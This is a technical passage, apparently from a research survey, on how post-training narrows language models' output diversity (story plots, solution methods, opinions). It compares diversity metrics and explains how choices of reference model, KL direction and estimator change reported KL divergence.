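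The narrowing was stronger on problems the model had trained on: about 45% of those had at most two clusters, compared with 22% of new problems. But this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. If more answers begin the same way, their later algebra will also match, even if the model would write varied algebra after a different beginning.

### Training that keeps the openings varied

Reinforcement learning does not always narrow the first step. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Zhou and Li found that accuracy rose from 0.447 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.508 after DPO and 0.613 after RLVR. At the same stages, the entropy of the first calculation was 1.189, 1.269 and 1.137 nats, and 1, 8 and 6 of 64 answers to the cookie problem worked backwards. The comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, so it misses any variety that supervised fine-tuning had already removed. It also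 has no control in which the same base model goes through a different sequence of stages, so we can't tell which feature of the training preserved the entropy.

In a controlled comparison on Countdown, the researchers fine-tuned the GRPO series' starting model on worked solutions and varied the number of solutions per problem. Coverage was 0.471 with one solution per problem, 0.551 with two, 0.709 with four and 0.766 with eight, compared with 0.268 for the GRPO model. The fine-tuned models were less accurate, at 0.333 or below compared with 0.429 for the GRPO model, but their accuracy rose along with coverage between one solution and four. The variety in the training examples affects how many solutions the model keeps.

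The researchers then ran 500 steps of GRPO on the model that had seen four solutions per problem. Over the last 100 steps, the entropy of its responses averaged only 0.085 nats. They do not report its coverage after this stage, but the low entropy suggests that a model that starts out varied can still lose variety during reinforcement learning.

### Tokens that change the outcome

The Countdown study examined the opening because the puzzle's structure makes it important. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched whole responses for tokens where sampling a different token would change the result. They call these forking tokens, which are similar to branching tokens.

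They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write one response by greedy decoding. At every position, they replaced the token with each alternative that had a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the response 30 times from there. A second model extracted the final answers, giving a distribution over answers at every position. A statistical test then found the positions where this distribution shifted abruptly. Analysing one response takes about a million tokens, so they used 30 examples from each of seven tasks.

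In one example, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and from that point nearly every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In a mathematics problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis for an unnecessary remark.

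The share of responses with at least one abrupt shift ranged from 0% on a coin-flipping task to 63% on joining the last letters of names. It was 27% on school mathematics and 43% on general knowledge questions. Most shifts in school mathematics came in the middle of the response, and in several tasks many came near the end. For these tasks, a rule that protected only the first few tokens would miss many of the places where the outcome is still undecided.

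Bigelow and colleagues included a story task, but it tests very little about plot. They gave the model the first sentence of a short story and two endings, and told it to finish with one of them. The likely ending changed abruptly in only 7% of the stories, or about two in 30. Across all tasks, in most responses without such a shift, the model gave one outcome a high probability throughout.

A second analysis of the same stories considered paths that the model had not taken. It estimated that the model had, on average, a 27% chance of finishing a story without drawing a token that would have shifted the probabilities of the two endings by about 42 percentage points or more. The chance of such a shift usually built up gradually over a response, although in some examples a few tokens accounted for much of it. If this holds for free stories, a plot could still change well after the first sentence.

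Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment in which "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a spaceship" would plausibly lead to different plots. The researchers did not sample continuations of the two sentences and compare them. They also studied a single model without comparing it to its reference model, so their results show where outcomes depend on a token but not whether training has narrowed the choice there.

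### Do stories lose their variety at the opening?

There is good reason to suspect that stories lose diversity at the opening. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sampled 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 11 words turned up in 88.3% of them. The words include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, lighthouses as settings, and occupations such as clockmaker and librarian. Writers usually introduce names, settings and occupations early, so a change in a few early tokens could produce this repetition.

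The words are rare in published fiction and in pretraining data, but they appear in preference data that the models' developers probably used. If a base model would seldom write such a story, collapsing onto it requires more KL divergence than collapsing onto a common plot, as in the earlier examples.

Stories that share names and settings can still have different plots. Two stories about a keeper called Elias may have nothing else in common. The name also may not affect what comes after it, so replacing "Elias" with another name might leave the rest of the story unchanged.

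Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best available evidence on supplied openings in *Narrative Flattening*. They cut human-written stories after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the text and had four versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo write the rest: the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. All four started from the same human opening, which had already set up the characters and the situation. If models lost variety only in how they begin, the four versions' continuations should have been about equally varied.

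Researchers measured how unevenly the topic shifts from sentence to sentence in stories from *The New Yorker* and in model continuations of them, since human writers tend to dwell on one thing and then jump to another. This unevenness was 8.0% below the human level in the base model's continuations, 15.1% below after supervised fine-tuning and 22.2% below after RLVR. Neutral sentences replaced strong emotions such as surprise and conflict, and style became more uniform across stories. The difference in style between continuations of magazine fiction and of amateur stories was also more than 90% smaller for the RLVR model than for human writers.

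Later text therefore loses some variety even when a human wrote the opening. This differs from Countdown, where training improved what the model did after a supplied opening. It is closer to the hypothetical story that turns sombre through hundreds of small word choices. But the measures cover rhythm, emotion and style, not plot, and a model could write flat prose about many different events. Part of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models may also come from the prompt format, because the base model received only the story and the others received an instruction.

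More evidence comes from mixing models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, first compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B on open-ended requests. Ten responses from the base model fell into 8.13 clusters on average, and ten from the aligned model into 2.58. A reward model scored the aligned responses much higher, 7.62 against 1.28.

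They then let both models write each response together. In one version, the base model writes the next word when its most likely token has a probability below a set threshold. Under other rules, the aligned model writes punctuation, formatting and function words. The best combination improved a joint score for diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest competing method. The tests included long stories, for which the team measured variety in plot structure and emotional course.

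This suggests that the base model can restore some variety without writing the whole response. Wang and colleagues' method can switch models at any word, so they did not test whether the restored variety came from the opening. One could test this by comparing 50 base-model tokens at the opening with 50 later on.

Prompts recover less of the lost diversity. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), several models took turns writing stories. Each model saw all the earlier stories and was told to write one as different as possible. Each model's stories became less similar to its own previous work, but the stories were still far more like one another than like human stories, and overall diversity hardly improved. Asking for a different method in Countdown also did little.

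The late Countdown model could still finish many of the solutions it no longer began. No experiment seems to have exchanged openings between a base model and an aligned model, as described earlier, and counted the resulting plots. So nobody knows whether an aligned model can likewise still tell the stories it no longer starts.

### Opinions that a model no longer recognises

For opinions, a more direct test of whether a lost alternative remains reachable gave a less encouraging result. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained separate copies of models towards each side of six contrasts in values, such as individualism and collectivism. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF on different models.

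When the prompt gave no guidance, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, which is the expected narrowing of the default. When the researchers told the models to answer from the opposing perspective, they complied less and less as training continued, even on topics the training had not covered.

A model might fail here because it can't tell which option matches the requested view, or because it can tell but still chooses the other. To separate these cases, the researchers asked the models to identify the option that expressed a given view. This ability declined at a similar rate, and on most questions where the models failed to follow the instruction, they also failed to identify the right option. So the models failed mostly because they couldn't tell which option matched the view.

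Brief further training reversed much of this. Dierking and colleagues took versions of Llama-3.1 that had almost entirely lost both abilities and trained them only to identify the matching option. Identification and instruction-following both rose to over 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. They caution that the two kinds of prompt are worded alike, so some of the gain may be transfer between similar tasks. Still, a handful of updates is unlikely to have taught the opposing values from scratch.

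Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training. This resembles the Countdown result in that the models could still produce a position they no longer chose. But the researchers used instructions to elicit the opposing position. They did not write the first words of an opposing answer and let the model continue, which would be closer to "Let me try: 4 *".

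The training signal was also far more one-sided than usual, because in most runs every example favoured the same view. A model trained on mixed preferences may keep more of its ability to follow instructions, and an alternative that becomes less likely during such training may be as recoverable as the recently abandoned openings in Countdown.

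## What do diversity measures register that KL does not?

Diversity scores measure how similar a model's responses to the same prompt are to one another, whereas KL divergence only compares the model with its reference. A diversity score needs only a set of responses, so it can show that a hundred stories share a plot even without a reference model. Common diversity measures can also give conflicting results, because some compare words, some meanings and some claims.

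### Five short stories and five scores

Suppose a model gives these five answers to one prompt:

- A keeper finds a letter and burns it.
- The old man discovers an envelope, then sets it alight.
- Someone writes to the lighthouse, but its keeper destroys the message.
- A keeper finds a letter and saves it.
- A captain loses her ship in a storm.

The first three describe the same events in different words. The fourth copies the first except for one verb, which reverses the ending.

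**Distinct n-grams.** An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides the number of different n-grams by the number we would expect from random draws:

$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\big(1 - (1 - 1/V)^{T}\big)},$$

where $U$ is the number of different n-grams, $T$ the total number and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is a correction for length, and for texts this short it is almost equal to $T$. The five stories contain 45 words, of which 31 are different, so the score for single words is 0.69. Averaging over runs of one to five words gives 0.85.

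**Mean embedding distance** is the average distance between all pairs of responses after a network such as Sentence-BERT (SBERT) turns each response into a vector. The distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the cosine is 0.9 for any two stories about the letter and 0.3 between the captain's story and any other, six pairs are at a distance of 0.1 and four at 0.7, for an average of 0.34.

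**Vendi Score.** This converts the same cosines into an effective number of dissimilar responses. Arrange them in a five-by-five table, divide every entry by 5, and find the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which show how the responses spread over independent directions and add up to 1. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score of five vectors is 1 if they are all identical and 5 if they are all at right angles. Here the eigenvalues are about 0.765, 0.175, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, so the score is about 2.1.

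A diversity score based on natural language inference (NLI) registers contradictions between responses. An NLI classifier estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The similarity of a pair is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders, and the diversity score is 1 minus the mean similarity. The score is 0 if all the responses imply one another and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. An ideal classifier would give a similarity of 1 to the three pairs of burning stories, −1 to the three pairs of a burning story and a saving story, and 0 to the four pairs with the captain. The mean is 0, so the score is 1.

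If we group the stories by plot, the clusters have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their semantic entropy is 0.95 nats, equivalent to about 2.6 equally likely plots.

Now replace "saves" with "torches", so that four of the stories end in the same way.

| Measure | Letter saved in one story | Letter burnt in all four |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.34 | 0.34 |
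| Vendi Score | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| NLI diversity | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.95 nats (2.6 plots) | 0.50 nats (1.6 plots) |

The table assumes that changing one verb doesn't move the vectors. A real network would move them slightly, but probably much less than the change of ending warrants. The NLI score reflects the change, but it is 1.0 in the middle column, the same as for five unrelated stories, even though three of these stories have the same plot.

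### Diversity across the training stages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues applied the first four measures to 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. These were the base model, three stages each of a reasoning version (Think) and a version that answers directly (Instruct), and six RL-Zero versions trained with reinforcement learning but without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Each model wrote 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, usually for 500 prompts per task. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. For the Think models, they removed the reasoning and scored only the final answers.

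The average embedding distance over the tasks was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective responses out of 16 to about 1.8. But variety of wording held steady or rose on many tasks.

The next table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

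| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |

Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the drop was so large because there were so few teachers. Instruct learned from more sources and had more variety left after the same stage. But its fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already narrowed, so its 38% reflects a large loss followed by a partial recovery. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the starting point.

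RL-Zero was trained without a KL penalty and kept most of the base model's variety, and all of it on stories. But a language model judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with about 97% for the final Think and Instruct models. RL-Zero's training did not reward good stories, so the model probably changed little on this task rather than improving without losing variety.

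The measures disagree most on stories. The final Think model's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but much more similar to one another in meaning (the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to 2.6). Part of the rise in EAD may come from the base model's repetitiveness at a low temperature. At its developers' recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1, the base model's EAD was 0.36.

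NLI diversity fell only slightly, from 1.16 for the base model to 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models still write logically distinct stories. The scores are weak evidence that the plots differ, because the classifier handles single sentences and the method therefore compares the first sentence of one story with the first of another, then the second with the second. The tenth sentences of two stories seldom imply each other, even if both stories are about a keeper and a letter. On contested questions, the Think model also scored slightly above 1, and the researchers say they can't tell whether this reflects a range of opinions or incoherence.

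They also tested whether reasoning before answering narrows the answers, by making the Think models skip it. They report that variety did not recover. Their figures support this for mathematics and code, but less well for summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled without reasoning, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Its win rate against reference summaries also fell from 38% to 12.5%, so the extra variety may have come largely from bad summaries.

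### Larger models tell narrower stories

Labels can describe a story's plot more directly than vectors do. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories that begin "Once upon a time". A separate language model gave every story a one-word label for each of eight features: summary, main character, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, worldbuilding and imagery. The researchers computed the entropy of the labels for each feature and averaged the eight values.

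Among base versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion, larger models wrote more varied stories. After instruction tuning, the trend reversed and the largest models wrote the least varied stories, so the gap in variety between a base model and its tuned version grew with size. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write up to 32 different stories in one response, raised the entropy but did not close the gap.

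Springer and colleagues think larger models lose more diversity because they fit the fine-tuning data more closely. In their training runs, models that assigned a higher likelihood to unseen fine-tuning examples generated less varied stories, and training on more examples reduced the variety further. They also fine-tuned a model on about 200,000 stories restricted to 5, 14 or 48 topics, and its stories varied more in topic when the training stories did.

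Springer and colleagues describe a model's output as a distribution $R(z)$ over meanings combined with a distribution $Q(y \mid z)$ over texts that express each meaning, the same division as between plot and wording. They point out that a KL constraint penalises departures from the reference without distinguishing whether it should preserve the distribution over meanings or the distribution over texts.

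Their remedy protects $R$ directly. They pretrain a model on documents in which short tags, such as a topic, a location or a person's name, precede each passage. During fine-tuning, the model learns to write responses that fit given tags, but the tags contribute almost nothing to the training signal. When someone asks the finished model for a story, it first writes its own tags and then a story to match them. With 2.5 billion parameters, the entropy was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the tags, so the tags recovered about 85% of the lost entropy. Accuracy on standard knowledge tests stayed within about a point. The method needs the tags during pretraining, so it can't repair an existing model. Adding them only during fine-tuning gave well under half of the gain at 1 billion parameters.

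The paper doesn't state the unit of these entropies, but it is probably bits. If so, an average feature had about 377 effective labels in the base model and 118 after ordinary fine-tuning, far more than most readers would use for the plots of fairy tales. The labeller can call one story "grief" and a very similar one "loss", and the procedure doesn't merge the two labels.

### Token entropy is a poor substitute

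Policy entropy takes less compute than any of these scores, and researchers often treat it as a measure of diversity. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, argued that varied tokens are necessary for varied meanings. Mohammadi had the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B continue a sentence about a company founder for 64 tokens. The entropy of the five most likely tokens at each position averaged 1.48 bits in the base model and 0.96 in the chat model, and Mohammadi concluded that the chat model was "incapable of producing semantically diverse outputs".

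The argument is right about the extreme case. The entropy of a model's whole responses divides into two parts,

$$H(\text{response}) = SE + \sum_c P(c)\, H(\text{response} \mid c),$$

so semantic entropy can't exceed the entropy of the responses. A model that writes one fixed text has one plot. But the chat model was nowhere near this limit. At 0.96 bits per token, 64 tokens carry about 61 bits, and choosing among 100 equally likely plots takes 6.6. The chat model had plenty of randomness for varied plots and evidently spent it on other things.

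Mohammadi's other experiments support this reading. When the two models invented 100 customers each, the base model used all 16 types of a popular personality test and the chat model used six. The chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35 years old and had only three nationalities, even though its average token was still fairly unpredictable.

An example from image generation separates the two quantities completely. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied models that turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step the network computes a mean, and the program adds random noise of a preset size. The entropy of a step with $d$ dimensions and noise variance $v_t$ is

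$$\frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi e\, v_t),$$

which doesn't contain the network's output at all. Reinforcement learning changes the means, so the policy entropy stays constant however much the pictures come to resemble one another. In the team's training runs it did stay constant while the variety of the finished pictures fell. A constraint on policy entropy would have had nothing to act on.

Tan and colleagues instead compute an entropy from the features that an image-recognition network extracts and reward the model for keeping it high. They report better combinations of quality and variety on two image models.

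A viewer never sees the intermediate steps of a generated image, but the tokens of a response are the text itself, so token entropy can't stay constant while all the responses become identical. It can stay constant while their plots become less varied, though. Over 500 tokens, an increase of 0.005 nats per token in the entropy of the wording would offset the loss of nine out of ten equally likely plots.

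### Is the lost variety only lost error?

A base model that gets a sum wrong in ten different ways will look more diverse than a model that always gets it right. If most of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, the loss matters little. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by computing the embedding distance over all 16 responses and again over only the correct ones. The figures below compare the base model with the final Instruct model on following checkable instructions such as a word limit (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K), and two sets of programming exercises (MBPP and HumanEval).

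| Task | Base, all responses | Base, correct only | Instruct, all responses | Instruct, correct only | Share of the drop that remains among correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Each share in the last column is one drop divided by the other. Karouzos and colleagues give lower figures in their text, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP, and don't explain how they averaged over models. The order of the tasks is the same either way. Nearly all of the narrowing on instruction-following is real, while the loss on HumanEval is mostly the disappearance of wrong programs.

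The table may understate the narrowing, because it counts a prompt only if a model answered it correctly at least twice. The base model solved MBPP problems in 19% of attempts and Instruct in 38%, so the base model's correct programs come disproportionately from the easier problems. Those problems may have fewer different solutions than hard ones.

A comparison of program structure shows a similar pattern. The researchers broke each correct program into the parts of its syntax tree and scored pairs of programs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no parts in common). Between the base model and the final Think model, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.59 on MBPP, but only from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval.

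Some of the variety lost in alignment came from wrong answers, but it was useful when the final answer was chosen by a vote. On GSM8K, the base model's first answer was right 56% of the time, and the most common of its 16 answers was right 80% of the time, because its mistakes were scattered while its correct answers agreed. The Think model gained only 0.4 points from voting, since it was already right 93% of the time and its answers were nearly all alike. Variety among correct answers seems to help too. RL-Zero's mathematics version and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about half the time on algebra problems, but RL-Zero had twice the variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

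Stories have no correct answer, so this test doesn't apply to them directly. Still, some of the base model's variety in stories probably comes from responses that fail in other ways. Springer and colleagues note that many texts from base models are poor or off topic, and a forum comment or an unfinished list would count as an unusual story. One could discard responses that aren't complete stories before scoring either model.

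### What the scores can miss

A sample of 16 responses can contain at most 16 clusters, and it usually gives too low a count even when the true number is below 16. The earlier model, which uses one plot half the time and spreads the rest over 1,000 others, has 63 effective plots. In a typical sample of 16 stories, eight share the most common plot and the other eight all differ, which gives an estimate of 5.7. If training raises the probability of the most common plot to 0.9, the true number falls to 2.8, and a typical sample with 14 stories sharing that plot and two others gives 1.6. The estimated loss is therefore less than fourfold, although the true loss is 22-fold.

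Collision probability is the chance that two responses match. The share of matching pairs in a sample estimates it without bias at any sample size, and 16 responses provide 120 pairs. The average over many prompts can therefore be accurate even though each prompt's estimate is rough. Mean embedding distance has the same advantage, but the Vendi Score does not, since it can't exceed the number of responses.

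Embedding vectors also respond to style, so stories with different plots can look similar if they share a tone. Conversely, a base model that answers one prompt with a story, a review and a script scores as more diverse partly because the format changes. The Vendi Score in the Olmo 3 study uses the same vectors as the embedding distance, so agreement between the two isn't independent evidence.

Clustering avoids this problem, but the result depends on who groups the stories and how. Sorting the five toy stories by subject puts the four letter stories together and gives 1.6 effective plots, while sorting by ending gives 2.6. Sorting by the one-word name of the main character gives three keepers, a man and a captain, which is also 2.6 but with different groups. Entropies are therefore comparable between models only if the same labeller used the same rule for both.

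The Olmo 3 scores also leave out variety in the reasoning, which the researchers removed before scoring. A Think model that tries three methods but always writes up the same one therefore scores as low on diversity as a model that can use only that method.

### Measuring both in nats

An embedding distance of 0.12 and a KL divergence of 5 nats have no common scale. The KL divergence between the two models' distributions over clusters does share a scale with sequence KL, because it is the plot part of the division between plot and wording. One can estimate it from samples:

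1. Draw the same number of responses from the aligned model and from its reference, for the same prompt and at temperature 1.
2. Mix the two sets, hide which model wrote which response, and have one labeller sort them all into clusters by one rule.
3. Count the clusters for each model and add a small number, such as 0.5, to every count.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two sets of proportions, with the aligned model first, and the semantic entropy of each.
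5. Estimate the sequence KL from the aligned model's responses, as the average logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

Suppose that 100 stories from the reference model fall into four plots with counts of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and 100 from the aligned model fall into the same plots with counts of 85, 10, 5 and 0. The semantic entropy drops from 1.28 to 0.52 nats, or from 3.6 effective plots to 1.7. The KL divergence between the plot distributions is 0.46 nats from the raw counts and 0.43 after adding 0.5 to each count. If the sequence KL were 5 nats, the change in plots would account for about a tenth of it, and changes in wording within each plot for the rest.

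The small additions to the counts matter when the aligned model tells a plot that never appears among the reference model's samples. They keep the estimate from being infinite, but it then depends heavily on the number added. If the aligned model told only a plot that was absent from 100 reference stories, the estimate would be about 5.3 nats with an addition of 0.5 and about 6.9 with 0.1. The true value could be much larger than either, and only more samples from the reference model would settle it. Reweighting the aligned model's stories could in principle give the plot's probability under the reference model, but for long texts a handful of stories would get nearly all the weight.

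Two identical models will usually appear to differ by chance. With four plots and 100 stories from each model, the apparent KL divergence is about 0.03 nats, and it grows with the number of clusters. Comparing two batches of responses from the reference model measures this noise, since any divergence between them is due to chance. Merging rare clusters reduces the noise and can only lower the true KL divergence between the plot distributions, so the result is a cautious estimate of how much the plots have changed.

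## Small compared with which model, and measured on whose text?

A reported KL divergence depends on the choice of reference model, texts, estimator, unit and sampling temperature. Each choice can change the figure severalfold for the same aligned model.

### The choice of reference

Suppose a base model tells 100 plots equally often. Supervised fine-tuning splits 95% of the probability equally among five of them and spreads the remaining 5% over the other 95. Reinforcement learning then leaves only one of the five. The effective number of plots falls from 100 to 7.1 and then to 1. The final model has a KL divergence of 1.66 nats from the fine-tuned model and 4.61 nats from the base model, or 0.0033 and 0.0092 nats per token over 500 tokens. A developer who penalises KL against the fine-tuned model, as is usual, would see only the smaller figure.

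A KL penalty against the fine-tuned model would also discourage the model from recovering the lost plots. A model that again told all 100 plots equally often would be 2.65 nats from the fine-tuned model, further than the model that tells only one.

The reference model varies between experiments, and even within one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) trained two models with reinforcement learning and used each model's starting checkpoint as its reference. One was the base model Qwen2.5-7B, and the other was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The same KL value would therefore measure Qwen's full divergence from its pretrained model, but only Llama's divergence since instruction training.

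d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested how much variety a penalty against the starting model can keep. They used five kinds of problem with many valid answers, and a program that identifies which solution a response has found. They concluded that the penalty can preserve only as much variety as the starting model has. It did well on Python exercises and a planning task, where that model's solutions were already varied.

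Measuring against both references takes little extra work, because the same responses can be used for both. For any response, the log-ratio between the aligned and the base model is the sum of two log-ratios, one between the aligned and the fine-tuned model and one between the fine-tuned and the base model. In the example, 4.61 is 1.66 plus 2.94, up to rounding. The second term is an average over the aligned model's stories, so it differs from the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and the base model, which is 2.65.

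Some training recipes also change the reference model during training. Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference to the current model can close the performance gap between runs with and without a KL penalty. Each reset also returns the measured KL to zero. If a model starts with 64 equally likely plots and drops half of the remaining ones in each of six intervals until one is left, with a reset after each interval, the reported KL never exceeds 0.69 nats. The KL from the original reference reaches 4.16 nats.

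Lambert's post-training lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes recipes from 2026, including those for the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that drop the reference model. They instead limit how far the model drifts from the slightly older copy that generated its training responses. A small divergence between those two copies does not indicate how far the model is from the base model.

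### Whose responses supply the text

Reverse and forward KL can differ greatly when the aligned model nearly stops telling some plots. For example, the reference model might tell 100 plots equally often, while the aligned model almost always tells one of them and splits a small remainder among the other 99.

| Probability left for the other 99 plots | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Chance that 100 stories include one of the 99 |
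|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.59 | 6.78 | 9.5% |
| 0.000001 | 4.61 | 13.62 | 0.01% |

Reverse KL gives the abandoned plots a weight of 0.001 or less, and forward KL gives them 0.99. Forward KL therefore keeps rising as these plots become rarer, although someone who read a hundred stories from each version of the aligned model would be unlikely to notice a difference. Reverse KL cannot exceed ln 100 here, while forward KL has no upper limit. An increase in forward KL from 6.8 to 13.6 doesn't mean that twice as much variety has been lost.

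The same weighting applies to wording. Suppose the two models also word the abandoned plots differently, by 10 nats per story in either direction. In the earlier case, where the aligned model leaves those plots a total probability of 0.001, this adds 0.01 nats to the reverse KL and 9.9 to the forward KL. After the aligned model commits to its usual plot, it may agree closely with the reference on the rest of the story, and per-token reverse KL averages over those tokens.

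The direction of the KL divergence hardly matters for small changes. When the probability of "keeper" goes from 0.5 to 0.52, both directions give 0.0008 nats. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and found that penalties in either direction gave a similar trade-off between reward and KL. They suggest that the two directions nearly agree when the models stay close. (They call the version with the reference model first "reverse KL".) But the models must be close at every token for this to hold. If they differ at only one token in 500, and the two directions give 4.59 and 6.78 nats there, the averages are still only 0.009 and 0.014 nats.

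Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, used forward KL as a training term. Before training, they sampled responses from the starting model and picked out the problems it nearly always solved. On those problems, the term rewarded the model for keeping its original correct responses likely. They applied no penalty on the rest. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on database queries. The scores are the percentage of problems solved at least once in several attempts, with 16 attempts for the query benchmarks, Bird and Spider, and between 8 and 64 for mathematics.

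| Model | Bird (same kind of data as in training) | Spider (other databases) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No penalty (GRPO) | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Forward KL had a clear advantage except on Bird, where it had none. The comparison changes more than the direction of the KL, because the forward term applied only to problems that the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The score also does not distinguish a model with one reliable way to solve a problem from a model with five. Forward KL is not always better, since in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reverse KL worked better on mathematics for a small Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful.

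The mathematics column illustrates why the choice of prompts also matters. The run with reverse KL was penalised only for changes on database prompts, and it lost more mathematical ability than the run without a penalty. A KL figure covers only the prompts it averages over, so a model with a low value on mathematics or code may still have changed a lot on stories.

### How training code estimates the divergence

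As noted earlier, training code estimates the sequence KL token by token from sampled responses. At each position of a response that the aligned model has written, let $p$ be the aligned model's probability for the token it chose and $q$ the reference model's. Three estimators are common:

$$K_1 = \ln\frac{p}{q}, \qquad K_2 = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\ln\frac{p}{q}\Big)^2, \qquad K_3 = \frac{q}{p} - 1 + \ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

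An estimator is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true value. $K_1$ is unbiased by definition. $K_3$ is never negative, and it is also unbiased because $q/p$ averages to 1 under the aligned model. $K_2$ approximates the KL only when the two models are close. In the example where the probability of "keeper" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the true KL is 0.368 nats, and the estimators behave as follows.

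| Estimator | Value if the token is "keeper" | Value if it is "captain" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| $K_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| $K_3$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

$K_3$ has no advantage over $K_1$ here. But if "keeper" rises only to 0.52, the standard deviation of $K_3$ is nearly a thousand times smaller than that of $K_1$, and the two models are at least this close on most tokens. That explains why many training frameworks prefer $K_3$. In simulations with 100 options, Tang and Munos found that $K_3$ had the lowest error overall, and that $K_2$ did better than $K_1$ on small samples but worse on large ones because of its bias.

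$K_3$ can be badly misleading about collapse, however. Suppose a single token chooses the plot, the reference model picks its favourite half the time, and the aligned model picks that same plot 99.9% of the time. The true KL is 0.69 nats. $K_3$ is 0.19 for each story with the favourite plot and 493 for each story with another plot. About 90% of batches of 100 stories contain only the favourite plot. In those batches $K_3$ averages 0.19, less than a third of the true KL, while $K_1$ averages 0.69. In the other batches $K_3$ averages more than 5, which makes its average over many batches correct.

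A program can also compute the KL at each position exactly by summing over the whole vocabulary. This removes the noise from the choice of token, but not from the choice of response. If the sampled responses all follow one plot, the sum still captures the full divergence at the position that determined the plot, because it includes the tokens that the model didn't write.

The estimator also affects what a penalty does. Training code can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it there. Shah and colleagues worked out what each combination does when the model trains on its own fresh responses:

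- **$K_1$ in the reward** gives the correct gradient for sequence-level reverse KL on average, and training was stable.
- **$K_1$ in the loss** gives a gradient that averages to zero. It adds noise but no penalty, whatever the value of β, and several runs became unstable.
- **$K_3$ in the reward** adds a bias, and training collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried.
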